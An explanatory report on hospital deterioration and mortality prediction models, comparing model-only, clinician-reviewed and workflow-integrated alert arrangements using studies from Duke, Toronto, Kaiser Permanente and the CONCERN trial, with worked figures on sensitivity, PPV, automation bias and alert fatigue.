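# Does clinician review make hospital prediction models safer? What the evidence shows

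## Hospital risk models and three ways of using them

A hospital risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of a future event, such as death, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or deterioration. Clinicians use "deterioration" broadly to mean a worsening that ends in death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) reported that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate and that staff are often late to step up their care. These delays are associated with higher mortality and longer stays. Hospitals install risk models hoping to act sooner.

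The models make many mistakes, so hospitals usually rely on a clinician to check the output, as do some laws. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this clinician the "final filter" and cautions that people do not always review machine output effectively or consistently. How much the check can achieve depends on the clinician's skill and on which patients the clinician gets to review. The way the hospital has built the model into its daily work mostly determines which patients those are.

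### From record to score

The simplest tools need no machine learning. A nurse can calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) without a computer by adding up points for abnormal vital signs.

Machine-learning models take in more of the record. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual steps in building one. Its model, from Duke University's hospitals, uses what staff know at admission to estimate the chance that a patient will die in hospital. The team began with 57 items in the electronic record: 33 laboratory tests, nine vital signs, ten medication items and five demographic facts. For each test and vital sign, software computed the lowest, highest and average value and the variance. For medicines, it counted how often staff had given each type. This produced 195 numbers per patient. The team left missing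 values marked as missing, because the lack of an order for a test can itself carry information about the patient.

The team had data on 43,180 past hospitalisations, including which ones ended in death. They fitted the model on three quarters of these and kept the rest for testing. Their method, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Finally, they calibrated the raw output to behave like a probability, so about one in ten patients with a score of 0.10 should die.

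A model of this kind can only learn the outcome its builders record. Sepsis, unlike death, is not easy to record. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that builders can define sepsis by diagnosis codes, surveillance criteria, what clinicians wrote or the treatment they gave, and that each choice yields a different model.

### From score to alert

A hospital turns scores into alerts by choosing a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a patient. A few measures describe how well the flags fall:

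- Sensitivity: of the patients who go on to have the event, the share that the system flags.
- Specificity: of the patients who do not have the event, the share that the system leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): of the flagged patients, the share who go on to have the event. The other alerts are false alarms.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but also lowers sensitivity. Brajer and colleagues calculated the effect for one model at a hospital that admits 100 patients a day. With the threshold at 0.01 (a 1% chance of death), the model flagged 88% of the patients who died, but it produced about 40 alerts a day, 38 of them false. At 0.04, sensitivity was 61%, with about 12 alerts a day, ten of them false. At 0.25, sensitivity was 26%, with 1.5 alerts a day and a PPV of 41%.

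PPV also depends on how common the event is. At a fixed sensitivity of 60%, the Duke model had a PPV of 12% in its original data, where 3.0% of patients died, and 8.5% in a later group, where 1.6% died. A PPV measured at one hospital is therefore little help in estimating the PPV at another unless the event is about as common in both.

The choice of threshold depends partly on how many alarms staff can handle, and statistical rules for choosing one can give impractical answers. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, tried several rules on a score that runs from 0 to 100 at a Korean hospital. (Several of the authors work for AITRICS, the company behind the score.) Maximising Youden's index, which is based on the sum of sensitivity and specificity, gave a cut-off of 15, with 78% sensitivity and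 19.2 alarms per 100 patient-days. Using the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against PPV, gave a cut-off of 60, with 19% sensitivity and 0.7 alarms per 100 patient-days. The team preferred to start from a tolerable workload, which they took to be 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, and chose a cut-off of 29, which gave 59% sensitivity and 6.4 alarms per 100 patient-days.

The results of these studies also depend on whether researchers count scores or patients. Edelson and colleagues examined 362,926 hospital stays at Yale New Haven Health, in the north-eastern United States. When they counted every score, a NEWS of 5 or more had a sensitivity of 51.5% for deterioration in the next 24 hours. When they counted patients, 84.2% of those who deteriorated had reached 5 at some point beforehand, but so had nearly a third of everyone in the study. Both results are correct, but one study's per-score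 figures can't be meaningfully compared with another's per-patient figures.

### One patient, three arrangements

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At two in the morning, her breathing rate is up, a blood test comes back abnormal, and her risk score crosses the threshold. What happens next depends on how the hospital uses the model.

In a **model-only** arrangement, the computer stores the patient's score without showing it to clinicians, and researchers later compare it with what happened to the patient. Brajer and colleagues ran their model this way, known as silent running, for two months in 2019. It produced scores at five every morning, covering 5,273 hospitalisations in all. Silent running gives the cleanest measure of a model's accuracy, because live alerts change the data researchers use to judge them. If an alert leads to early treatment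 and the patient recovers, the record shows a flagged patient who never deteriorated, and a useful alert looks like a false alarm. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, warn that a model retrained on such records may learn that high-risk patients are safe.

In a **clinician-reviewed** arrangement, the alert goes first to a clinician who is not treating the patient. At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, nurses check alerts before the ward hears of them. The reviewer checks the patient's record for an explanation and calls the ward if the findings are worrying. If a surgeon has already examined her and recorded a harmless cause, the reviewer closes the alert without interrupting the ward team. The ward team also never learns about an alert that the reviewer closes by mistake.

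In a **workflow-integrated** arrangement, the alert goes straight to the team treating the patient or to a rapid response team (staff with critical-care skills who come to assess ward patients). The hospital decides in advance how they must respond, for example by examining her within half an hour. This examination serves as the review, and it lets them see her colour and ask how she feels, which someone reviewing only her records cannot do. But each false alarm sends them to a bedside unnecessarily.

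A model is workflow-integrated when its output has a set response. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) found that scores reached staff through pop-up windows, dashboards, ranked worklists, links to ready-made treatment orders and messages to a named team. A dashboard that nobody is required to open would not count as workflow-integrated. Abdelqader and colleagues go further, saying that a tool is not ready for practice if no one can explain what should happen differently when its output appears.

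If her score had stopped just below the threshold, there would have been no alert to prompt the reviewer to open her record or the rapid response team to come. She would have depended on the ward staff noticing for themselves, as she would in a hospital with no model.

### What a reviewer can and cannot add

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 60 will deteriorate. A model with 50% sensitivity would flag 30 of them and miss the other 30. With 95% specificity, it would also flag 5% of the 940 patients who will not deteriorate, which is 47 people. Of the 77 alerts, 30 would be true, a PPV of 39%.

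If a reviewer passes on 90% of the true alerts and 40% of the false ones, the ward receives 27 true alerts and 19 false ones. PPV rises to 59%, and the ward handles 46 alerts instead of 77. But sensitivity falls from 50% to 45%, because the reviewer wrongly closed three true alerts and could not add any. **A check that covers only flagged patients cannot raise sensitivity at a fixed threshold**, because the reviewer never sees the patients the model missed, 30 in this example. Even a perfect reviewer, who kept all 30 true alerts and closed all 47 false ones, would leave sensitivity at 50%.

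The same holds for any pair of tests in which only those positive on the first get the second. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives the general formulas, and the invented figures fit them:

- Net sensitivity = first sensitivity × second sensitivity = 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45
- Net specificity = first specificity + (1 − first specificity) × second specificity = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98

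The reviewer's rates in these calculations have to come from patients the model has already flagged, because a clinician's accuracy across a whole ward may not carry over to that group. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that two tests' errors are often correlated, and that the performance of the two in sequence depends on how strongly.

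Raising the alert threshold also reduces false alarms and takes no staff time, so a reviewer should do better than that. In the Duke figures, raising it from 0.04 to 0.06 keeps nearly nine in ten of the true alerts and about six in ten of the false ones. The hypothetical reviewer does better, keeping nine in ten true alerts and four in ten false ones, but a reviewer who kept nine in ten true alerts and seven in ten false ones would not.

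The main benefit of review may be that it lets the hospital use a lower threshold. Suppose the hospital lowers it until sensitivity is 70% and specificity 88%. The model now flags 42 of the 60 patients who will deteriorate and 113 of those who will not, giving a PPV of 27%, which may be too low for a ward to accept. The same reviewer cuts this to 38 true and 45 false alerts. Sensitivity is then 63% and PPV 46%, both higher than at the original setting without review, and the ward gets 83 alerts instead of 77. However, the reviewer has to check 155 records instead of 77, and these results assume that the reviewer remains as accurate when nearly three in four alerts are false. The reviewer has to keep at least 71% of the true alerts to catch as many patients as the original setting did without review, which was 30.

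Another rule is to act if *either* the model flags a patient or a clinician is worried about them, which Fanshawe and colleagues call "believe the positive". Suppose that, at the original threshold, ward staff use their own judgment and worry about 12 of the 30 deteriorating patients the model missed and 45 of the 893 unflagged patients who will not deteriorate. Staff would then act on 42 patients who deteriorate and 92 who do not. Sensitivity rises to 70% and PPV falls to 31%.

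| Invented example: 1,000 patients, 60 deteriorate | True alerts | False alerts | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no review | 30 | 47 | 50% | 39% |
| Original threshold, reviewer filters alerts | 27 | 19 | 45% | 59% |
| Lower threshold, no review | 42 | 113 | 70% | 27% |
| Lower threshold, reviewer filters alerts | 38 | 45 | 63% | 46% |
| Original threshold, either model or clinician worried | 42 | 92 | 70% | 31% |

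The either-or rule usually adds false alarms, but according to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the share of healthy patients it flags cannot exceed the sum of the shares flagged by clinicians and the model separately. The gain in sensitivity depends on whether clinicians and models miss different patients. If staff worry only about patients the model also flags, the rule adds nothing. It also requires a different kind of work, because someone has to monitor the 923 patients without an alert.

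### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Real reviewers don't pass on alerts at fixed rates, as the invented reviewer does. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgment conflicts with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. In the example, a reviewer inclined to agree with the model might pass on 80% of the false alerts instead of 40%. PPV after review would then be 42%, barely above the model's 39% without review, and the hospital would still have lost three true alerts.

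The bias can also occur when the system raises no alert. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on judgment in nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged anything. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision-support tools, calls this "AI Omission Trust". It would do harm under the either-or rule, because staff would worry about fewer patients on their own account.

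Alert fatigue is the fall in attention to alerts that comes from receiving many that need no action. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished two possible mechanisms. Staff may have too much work and too much noise to sort through, or they may grow numb to an alert they have seen many times. If a tired reviewer kept only 60% of the true alerts at the lower threshold, 25 would remain, fewer than the higher threshold gave with no reviewer. On real wards, staff have ignored an even larger share of alerts. Amusa and colleagues describe two Duke hospitals where alerts based on NEWS fired 175,357 times. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the researchers found no clear change in transfers to intensive care or deaths.

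### What different studies can show

Silent running can show how accurate a model is, but not whether patients do better once a hospital uses it. To find that out, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without the model. Fosset and colleagues stress that a hospital cannot credit a model with a change in its death rate if it only tracks that rate after switching the model on.

A **before-and-after study** compares a hospital's results with its own past. This design is inexpensive and often the only one a hospital can manage, but anything else that changed in the meantime can also affect the result. In *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI*, a study of a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals, the "before" period coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. A comparison group that never got the model helps because it shows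 how outcomes changed without it. Adding one can also weaken an apparent benefit. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, includes a programme whose before-and-after figures suggested fewer deaths. When the researchers compared the change with that in a control group, the estimate was imprecise and compatible with no effect.

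In a **staggered rollout**, hospitals or wards start using the model on different dates, so researchers can compare those that have it with those still waiting during the same month. The design is much stronger when the order is random. If managers choose the order, the keenest or best-staffed hospitals may go first, and their patients might have done better anyway. In the randomized version, called a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the model on a randomly drawn date. *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions*, a trial protocol for patients with severe brain injury, spreads these switches over 30 months.

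A **randomised trial** deals with most of these problems, but randomising individual patients works poorly for alerts. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* explains that clinicians may learn the rule from patients in one group and apply it to patients in the other, which makes the difference between the groups harder to detect. Researchers therefore prefer to randomise whole hospitals or, failing that, clinicians. With few hospitals or clinicians to randomise, the groups can be unbalanced. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, randomised 79 physicians at a Dutch hospital and found that 38% of the patients in one group were outpatients, compared with 27% in the other.

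In a trial of more than 12,000 patients, anaesthetists who saw a model's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery on screen gave more preventive drugs, but their patients were sick just as often. The researchers then ran a before-and-after study in the same department, adding a treatment recommendation next to the risk. Prescribing changed again, and this time patients did better. The recommendation may well have made the difference, but 34 of the 42 physicians in the second study had taken part in the first and received its results, which could have changed their habits too.

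Kappen and colleagues could not say why the first attempt had failed, because the trial had tested the predictions, the physicians' response and the drugs together, as a "package deal". The predictions may have been too weak, the physicians may have changed their prescribing too little, or the drugs may have worked less well than expected. A trial of a hospital alert programme has the same problem. If deaths fall, the cause could be the model, the nurse who screened its alerts, or the extra visits from a rapid response team, and a null result is just as hard to explain. Interviews and records of what staff did at each step can narrow down the explanations, and Kappen and colleagues recommend planning for them from the start. To measure the effect of the review step alone, a trial would have to hold the model, the threshold and the bedside response constant, and randomise only whether a clinician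 checks the alert before it goes out.

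## What clinicians and models each catch: the Toronto ward study

Acting on either a model's alert or a clinician's worry catches more patients only if the two miss different ones. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, measured how far they differ among general medicine patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The hospital had no early warning system at the time, so staff made their predictions without seeing a score. (It later deployed one called CHARTWatch. Four of the authors are co-inventors of a similar system, which a start-up called Signal1 acquired.)

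### Asking the staff and scoring the patients

On weekdays between 30 April and 28 August 2019, a research assistant visited the ward and asked nurses, residents (doctors in specialist training) and attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge) which of their own patients were likely to die or need intensive care at any point during their stay. The staff made 3,374 predictions about 960 hospitalisations: 1,264 from 23 attending physicians, 1,097 from 20 residents and 1,013 from 129 nurses. They had met and examined their patients, whereas many comparisons of doctors with software give the doctors only a written case or a photograph.

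The model was a neural network that processed a patient's record in six-hour blocks, carrying a summary from each block to the next. It used vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, housing status and whether the patient had come from intensive care. The team trained it on 22,361 earlier hospitalisations. They removed the last six hours before each death or transfer from the training data, because signs that appear once the event is under way predict it very well but give staff no time to act.

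To set the alert threshold, the team asked physicians and nurses how many false alarms they could accept. The staff wanted no more than two for every true alarm, fearing that more would cause alarm fatigue and too much extra work. Two false alarms per true one is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 33%. The team set the target slightly lower, at 30%, and chose the score that produced it in the training data. Sensitivity was then whatever the model achieved at that threshold. Among the 960 hospitalisations in 2019, counting any alert during the stay, PPV was 34% and sensitivity was 60%.

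### Two lists with little overlap

To compare the staff with the model, the researchers drew one staff prediction at random for each hospitalisation and took the model's highest score in the 48 hours before that prediction. They counted the patient as flagged by the model if that score was above the threshold. They repeated the draw 500 times and reported the median results.

| Who flagged the patient | Patients | Died or went to intensive care | Went to intensive care | Died |
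|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Model only | 23 | 34.8% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Clinician only | 54 | 26.5% | 7.8% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 872 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

The clinicians and the model agreed on 92% of patients, but mostly on patients neither had flagged. Together they flagged 88 patients, and only 11 were on both lists. Two unrelated lists of the same lengths would have shared two or three patients by chance.

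The clinicians and the model each identified some at-risk patients whom the other missed. Among patients whom neither flagged, 3.7% had an event, compared with 34.8% of those whom only the model flagged and 26.5% of those whom only the clinicians flagged. The share was 60% among patients whom both flagged, but that figure is less certain because it comes from about seven events in 11 people.

The model was better at predicting transfers to intensive care, while physicians were better at predicting deaths. Of the patients whom only a clinician flagged, far more died than went to intensive care, probably in part because staff know which patients are near the end of life and will not be moved there. Those predictions are correct, but a rapid response team could do little with them.

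The clinicians and the model had nearly equal F1 scores, 0.33 and 0.32, while NEWS scored 0.12. The model seems to do better on the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who has the event ranks above one who does not (0.5 is no better than guessing). Its AUC was 0.77 and the clinicians' was 0.64. But the clinicians only answered yes or no, so all the patients they flagged were tied with each other, as were all the patients they didn't flag. Ties lower the AUC, so most of the gap could come from the form of the question.

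Verma and colleagues also found lower F1 scores for nurses (0.27) than for residents (0.38) or attending physicians (0.37). They advise caution because they did not design the study to compare professions.

### What acting on either flag would have gained

If the ward had acted whenever a clinician or the model flagged a patient, it would have caught 49% of the events, with a PPV of 33%. Verma and colleagues report this as a gain in sensitivity of 16% over clinicians alone and 24% over the model alone. These gains are in percentage points, as the counts in the agreement table show. Clinicians flagged 65 patients, of whom about 21 had an event, and the model flagged 34, of whom about 15 did. There were 61 events in all, so sensitivity was about 34% for the clinicians and 24% for the model. Acting on either flag would therefore have caught roughly 40% more events than the clinicians alone and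 about twice as many as the model alone.

| Rule (counts worked out from the agreement table) | Patients flagged | Events caught, of 61 | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 65 | 21 | 34% | 32% |
| Model alone | 34 | 15 | 24% | 43% |
| Either | 88 | 29 | 47% | 33% |
| Both | 11 | 7 | 11% | 60% |

(The either-or sensitivity comes out at 47% here and 49% in the paper because the paper takes the median of each result separately.)

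Adding the model's alerts to the clinicians' list would have meant looking at 23 more patients, about eight of whom had an event. That is roughly two false alarms for each true one, the limit the staff had set. If clinicians and the model had missed patients independently, flagging everyone on either list would have caught about 50% of the patients who had an event. The combined list came close to that, which is the most two lists of this quality could catch unless they overlapped less than expected by chance.

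Combining the clinicians' and the model's flags would still have missed about 32 of the 61 events. For transfers to intensive care, which are closer to what an early warning system is for, it would have caught about 11 of 31, based on the table's percentages.

The model's sensitivity was 24% in this comparison but 60% elsewhere in the paper, for the same threshold and hospitalisations, apparently because the comparison gave it less time to raise an alert. The 60% appears to count an alert at any time in the stay before the event, while the 24% counts only alerts in the 48 hours before one randomly chosen staff prediction, even though the event could come at any later point in the stay. Many alerts would have fallen outside that window, since the median time from first alert to event in the whole-stay results was 117 hours, nearly five days. The short window made the comparison fair, because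 the clinicians also got only one prediction per stay. But it means that neither the 24% nor the clinicians' 34% is a good estimate of what each would catch if predictions were made every day.

The paper's main text does not compare the either-or rule with lowering the model's threshold until the model alone flags 88 patients. A lower threshold might have produced some of the gain without input from staff.

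Using clinicians to filter the model's alerts could also remove many of the true ones. If a reviewer passed on an alert only when they were already worried about the patient, the ward would hear about only the 11 patients whom both the clinicians and the model flagged. PPV would rise from 43% to 60%, but sensitivity would fall from 24% to 11%, because the reviewer would close about eight of the model's 15 true alerts, those for patients whom only the model had flagged. A reviewer would keep these alerts only if looking at the record or the patient changed their mind, and the Toronto study did not test how often that happens.

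### The same pattern with a commercial score

Arnold, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system*, had already found much the same at a 792-bed US teaching hospital. At the end of the day shift, they asked interns (first-year doctors) to estimate the percentage chance that each of their patients would deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Deterioration meant a cardiac or respiratory arrest, a call to the rapid response team or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. They compared the estimates with the Rothman Index, a commercial score based on vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. The hospital's record system displayed the index, but informal polling suggested that the doctors did not look at it.

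The study covered 1,874 patient-days, 35 of them with an event. The AUC was 0.70 for the interns and 0.73 for the index, a difference well within what chance could produce. With so few events, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.12 or more, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either.

The researchers set a cutoff for the interns' estimates that classed about 12% of patient-days as high risk, roughly the same share as the index. The interns caught 13 of the 35 events and the index caught 14, but only seven events were caught by both. An event followed 11.5% of the patient-days that both rated high risk, about 4% of those that only one rated high risk, and 1.0% of the rest.

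Acting on a flag from either would have caught 20 of the 35 events (57%), but it would have produced 396 flags, about 19 false alarms for every true one. The Toronto staff would have rejected that many false alarms. Events are rarer in a 24-hour window than over a whole stay (1.9% here, 6.4% in Toronto), and nobody had set this cut-off according to how many false alarms the ward would tolerate.

Arnold and colleagues also combined the two sets of ratings in a statistical model. Its AUC was 0.78 in the main results, though the abstract gives 0.75. Both figures are higher than the AUC for the interns or the index alone, but the team appears to have fitted and tested the model on the same 35 events, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is.

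They note that the doctors making the predictions were also treating the patients, so a justified worry that led to successful treatment would count as a false alarm, just as a useful live alert can. The same problem applies to Toronto. Nobody at either hospital was acting on the model's scores, so this error makes only the clinicians look less accurate.

### The price of catching more

Sensitivity was about half in both hospital studies. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined the trade-offs of much higher sensitivity. Unlike the hospital studies, theirs used 2,000 text messages that patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, sent to their care teams. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing any software's output, and 165 messages (8.2%) described a hazard, such as worsening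 drug use or a problem in pregnancy.

The team ran 13 tools on the messages, from keyword rules to large language models. None reached both 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the standard the team had set for working without a physician, and no combination did either. GPT-5.5 with a safety prompt, for example, caught 32% of the hazards with 86% specificity. The team then asked what would happen if the software only had to choose which messages a clinician should read, and reported two policies:

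- **A single screen.** A simple statistical model based on the words in the message, with a low threshold, sends 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician. Sensitivity is 0.855, and 12 hazards per 1,000 messages go unflagged.
- **Two or more tools.** A clinician sees every message that at least two of the 13 tools flag. This sends 878 of every 1,000 messages, with a sensitivity of 0.939 and five hazards unflagged.

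Under the second policy, clinicians read 149 more messages than under the first. These contain seven more hazards, or about one in every 21 messages, compared with about one in every ten under the first policy. Choosing the 149 at random would have worked almost as well, because the first policy leaves 271 messages unread with 12 hazards among them, so a random 149 would contain six or seven. When clinicians read nearly everything, the tools add very little, and most of the extra safety comes from the additional reading.

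**No clinician reviewed the flagged messages.** Physicians supplied the labels, and Basu and colleagues assumed that reviewers would catch every hazard that reached the queue. The sensitivities of 0.855 and 0.939 are therefore upper limits. If reviewers recognised nine in ten of the hazards they read, sensitivity would be 0.77 under the first policy, below the team's minimum target of 0.80, and 0.85 under the second. Reviewers might struggle to sustain even that rate, because more than 90% of the messages in the queue are harmless. The team also chose the threshold for the single screen by searching over the same 2,000 messages, so its results may be slightly worse on new ones.

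### Putting nurses' concern into the model

A hospital can also give the model clinicians' knowledge as data. Nurses often notice a change in a patient's colour or alertness before the vital signs change. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, they write these concerns in the electronic record, where colleagues rarely look at them, even though they are a valid reason to act without waiting for the vital signs to change.

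The CONCERN system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) looks for signs of that worry in patient records. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often and at unusual times, and each check leaves a time-stamped entry. The system uses the pattern of entries to calculate an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see, so the nurse does not have to persuade anyone or fill in an extra form.

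Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tried to measure how much this information adds. They used past records from 63,285 intensive care patients in the United States to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. The Modified Early Warning Score, a points system based mainly on vital signs, had a sensitivity of 24% and a PPV of 12%. A model that used only how often nurses recorded observations, not the values themselves, had a similar sensitivity (23%) and a higher PPV (19%). Combining the two raised sensitivity to 28% and PPV to 26%.

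Some of the improvement over the points system may come from fitting the combined model to the data, which usually helps, whereas the points are fixed. Comparing the combined model with the one based on nurses' entries alone is fairer because both were fitted, and PPV still rose from 19% with entries alone to 26% with the combination. Frequent entries are also an imperfect sign of concern, since a nurse in intensive care may record more because a doctor has ordered closer monitoring.

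Rossetti and colleagues published a randomised trial of CONCERN in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians, reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Wan and colleagues report that the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN and stays were 11.2% shorter. The raw death rate was about 42% lower, so the 35.6% figure presumably includes an adjustment for differences between the units.

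Patients in the CONCERN units were roughly 25% more likely to go to intensive care, according to *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, a statement from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which led the trial. Yet the trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. The extra transfers may be part of how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients early enough to help them. They also show a weakness in studies like the Toronto one, which combine deaths and transfers into a single total. That total could stay the same even if a system prevented deaths by sending patients to intensive care sooner.

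The trial is much stronger evidence of benefit to patients than any of the prediction studies, but it does not isolate the effect of nurses' concern, let alone of a review step. The units received a model, a display and training together, and Wan and colleagues accept that any of these could have contributed. Nurses' judgment also came in before the model produced a score, and the trial did not assign anyone to check each alert before it reached the ward.

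### Independent judgments and shared ones

The Toronto clinicians and the interns gave their opinions without consulting a score. This independence let the researchers show that clinicians and models each had information the other lacked, which is a good reason to think that review might help. But a clinician who sees the score first no longer gives an independent opinion. A doctor who would have worried about one of the 54 patients that only clinicians flagged might relax because there was no alert, which is automation bias. A doctor who would have called a patient low risk might dismiss the alert, and the model's contribution would be lost.

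Verma and colleagues could not show the model's predictions to staff in real time. They think regular feedback from a model might sharpen clinicians' judgment or make clinicians depend on the model. The study ran only during weekday working hours. On nights and weekends, fewer staff are present and their own predictions may be worse, so the model could add more, but staff could also have less time to check its predictions.

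The either-or result comes from combining two separate lists afterward. To get the same result in practice, a ward would have to ask staff which patients they were worried about before showing them the scores, then act on both lists.

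## Kaiser Permanente: nurses who check alerts before the ward hears of them

In Toronto, clinicians listed patients at risk separately from the model. At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, nurses check the model's list in a programme called the Advance Alert Monitor. Flagged patients died less often once a hospital adopted the programme. But the programme introduced the nurses' check together with dedicated response staff and a new route to palliative care, which treats the symptoms of serious illness and helps patients decide what treatment they want.

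### What happens after an alert

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe the sequence, and AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) adds some of the working rules:

1. Every hour, software calculates a risk score for each patient on a general ward or a step-down unit (one level below intensive care). It uses laboratory tests, vital signs, alertness, long-term illnesses, time in hospital and the patient's wishes about resuscitation.
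2. If the estimated risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours is 8% or more, an alert appears on a dashboard that specially trained nurses watch remotely, day and night.
3. A remote nurse reads the patient's record.
4. The remote nurse calls the rapid response nurse at the hospital, and the two go over the case together.
5. The rapid response nurse carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician. The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to act and document the response.
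6. The physician can start a rescue plan, which may include an early move to intensive care, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
7. The remote nurse keeps following the record to make sure that the hospital staff have done their part.

Deterioration here means an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or a death on the ward when the patient had wanted full resuscitation. The model is a logistic regression, a standard formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The team fitted it to 649,418 past hospitalisations, 19,153 of which included a deterioration.

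The programme therefore has two reviews, one from the record and one at the bedside. The remote nurse can add to the model's assessment by reading other clinicians' notes, which Escobar and colleagues do not list among its inputs. But if the bedside staff have not yet entered a worrying blood pressure, the model and the remote nurse will both miss it.

The alerts give 12 hours' warning, which leaves time for two reviews. During the pilot, staff ranked them third in priority, behind cardiac arrests and ordinary calls to the rapid response team. If a patient were already collapsing, there would be no time for someone to read the record before responding.

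### Why Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff

Kaiser first tried the model without remote nurses at two hospitals, South San Francisco from November 2013 and Sacramento from April 2014. The score appeared on physicians' patient lists and was updated every six hours, according to *Piloting electronic medical record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* (Escobar, Turk and colleagues, 2016). The system sent no messages, so staff had to open the list to see the score. In the first two years, the system scored 26,386 patients and produced 3,881 alerts for 1,413 of them, an average of nearly three each.

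The pilot hospitals had no way to track who had responded to an alert. Kaiser's leaders also worried about lawsuits, because a risk score in the record becomes part of the clinical information, and failing to act on it could count as malpractice. They allowed the pilot on condition that clinicians were trained and each alert had an agreed response.

When Kaiser extended the programme to its other 19 hospitals, it stopped showing the scores to ward staff and had the remote nurses check alerts before they reached the rapid response team, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) report in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*. Escobar and colleagues say the aim was to minimise alert fatigue. Having a remote nurse follow each case also dealt with the tracking problem.

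Hiding the scores from ward staff had a drawback. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes pilot clinicians "chasing the alert", which meant noticing a score rising towards the threshold and treating the patient before it got there. Rapid response nurses also used the scores to decide whom to visit on their rounds. Ward staff who cannot see the scores can do neither, so a patient just below the threshold loses that extra attention. But they also can't be falsely reassured by a low score, though they might be by the lack of a phone call.

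### Which alerts the nurses stopped

Published accounts differ on whether the remote nurse filters alerts. Escobar and colleagues write that the nurse reviewed the record and contacted the rapid response nurse, but they do not mention the remote nurse closing alerts. Paulson and colleagues describe the same two steps, followed by a joint review. According to AHRQ, the nurse calls only if the record confirms signs of possible deterioration, and Kaiser Permanente says the nurse contacts the hospital team "if indicated". Under the first two accounts, the remote nurse prepares cases for someone else to judge, and this step would lose few or no true alerts.

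**Neither Escobar and colleagues nor AHRQ reports what share of alerts the nurses passed on.** They also don't list reasons for stopping an alert, beyond AHRQ's general test of whether the record confirms the risk. The pilot suggests one likely reason: the ward team already has the problem under control. The response team in the pilot learned this from the ward staff, but a remote nurse has to find it in the notes.

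The audits AHRQ describes cover the response to alerts. Remote nurses check whether rapid response nurses have assessed the patient and recorded what they did within three hours, and compliance has stayed above 90%. AHRQ does not describe a similar check on alerts that a remote nurse closed. Kaiser could do one with fairly little effort by counting how many of those patients later deteriorated or by having a second nurse read a sample of the records.

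Such an audit would matter because most alerts look like false alarms when judged over 12 hours. Dummett and colleagues reported that staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each true case, a PPV of 8% to 10%. A nurse who sees about ten false alarms for every true one could easily start closing alerts too quickly. Yet many of the false alarms are for very sick people. In hospitals without the programme, 20.4% of the patients who reached the threshold died within 30 days. If a nurse closed an alert because the patient seemed safe for the night, the patient could also miss an early conversation about palliative care.

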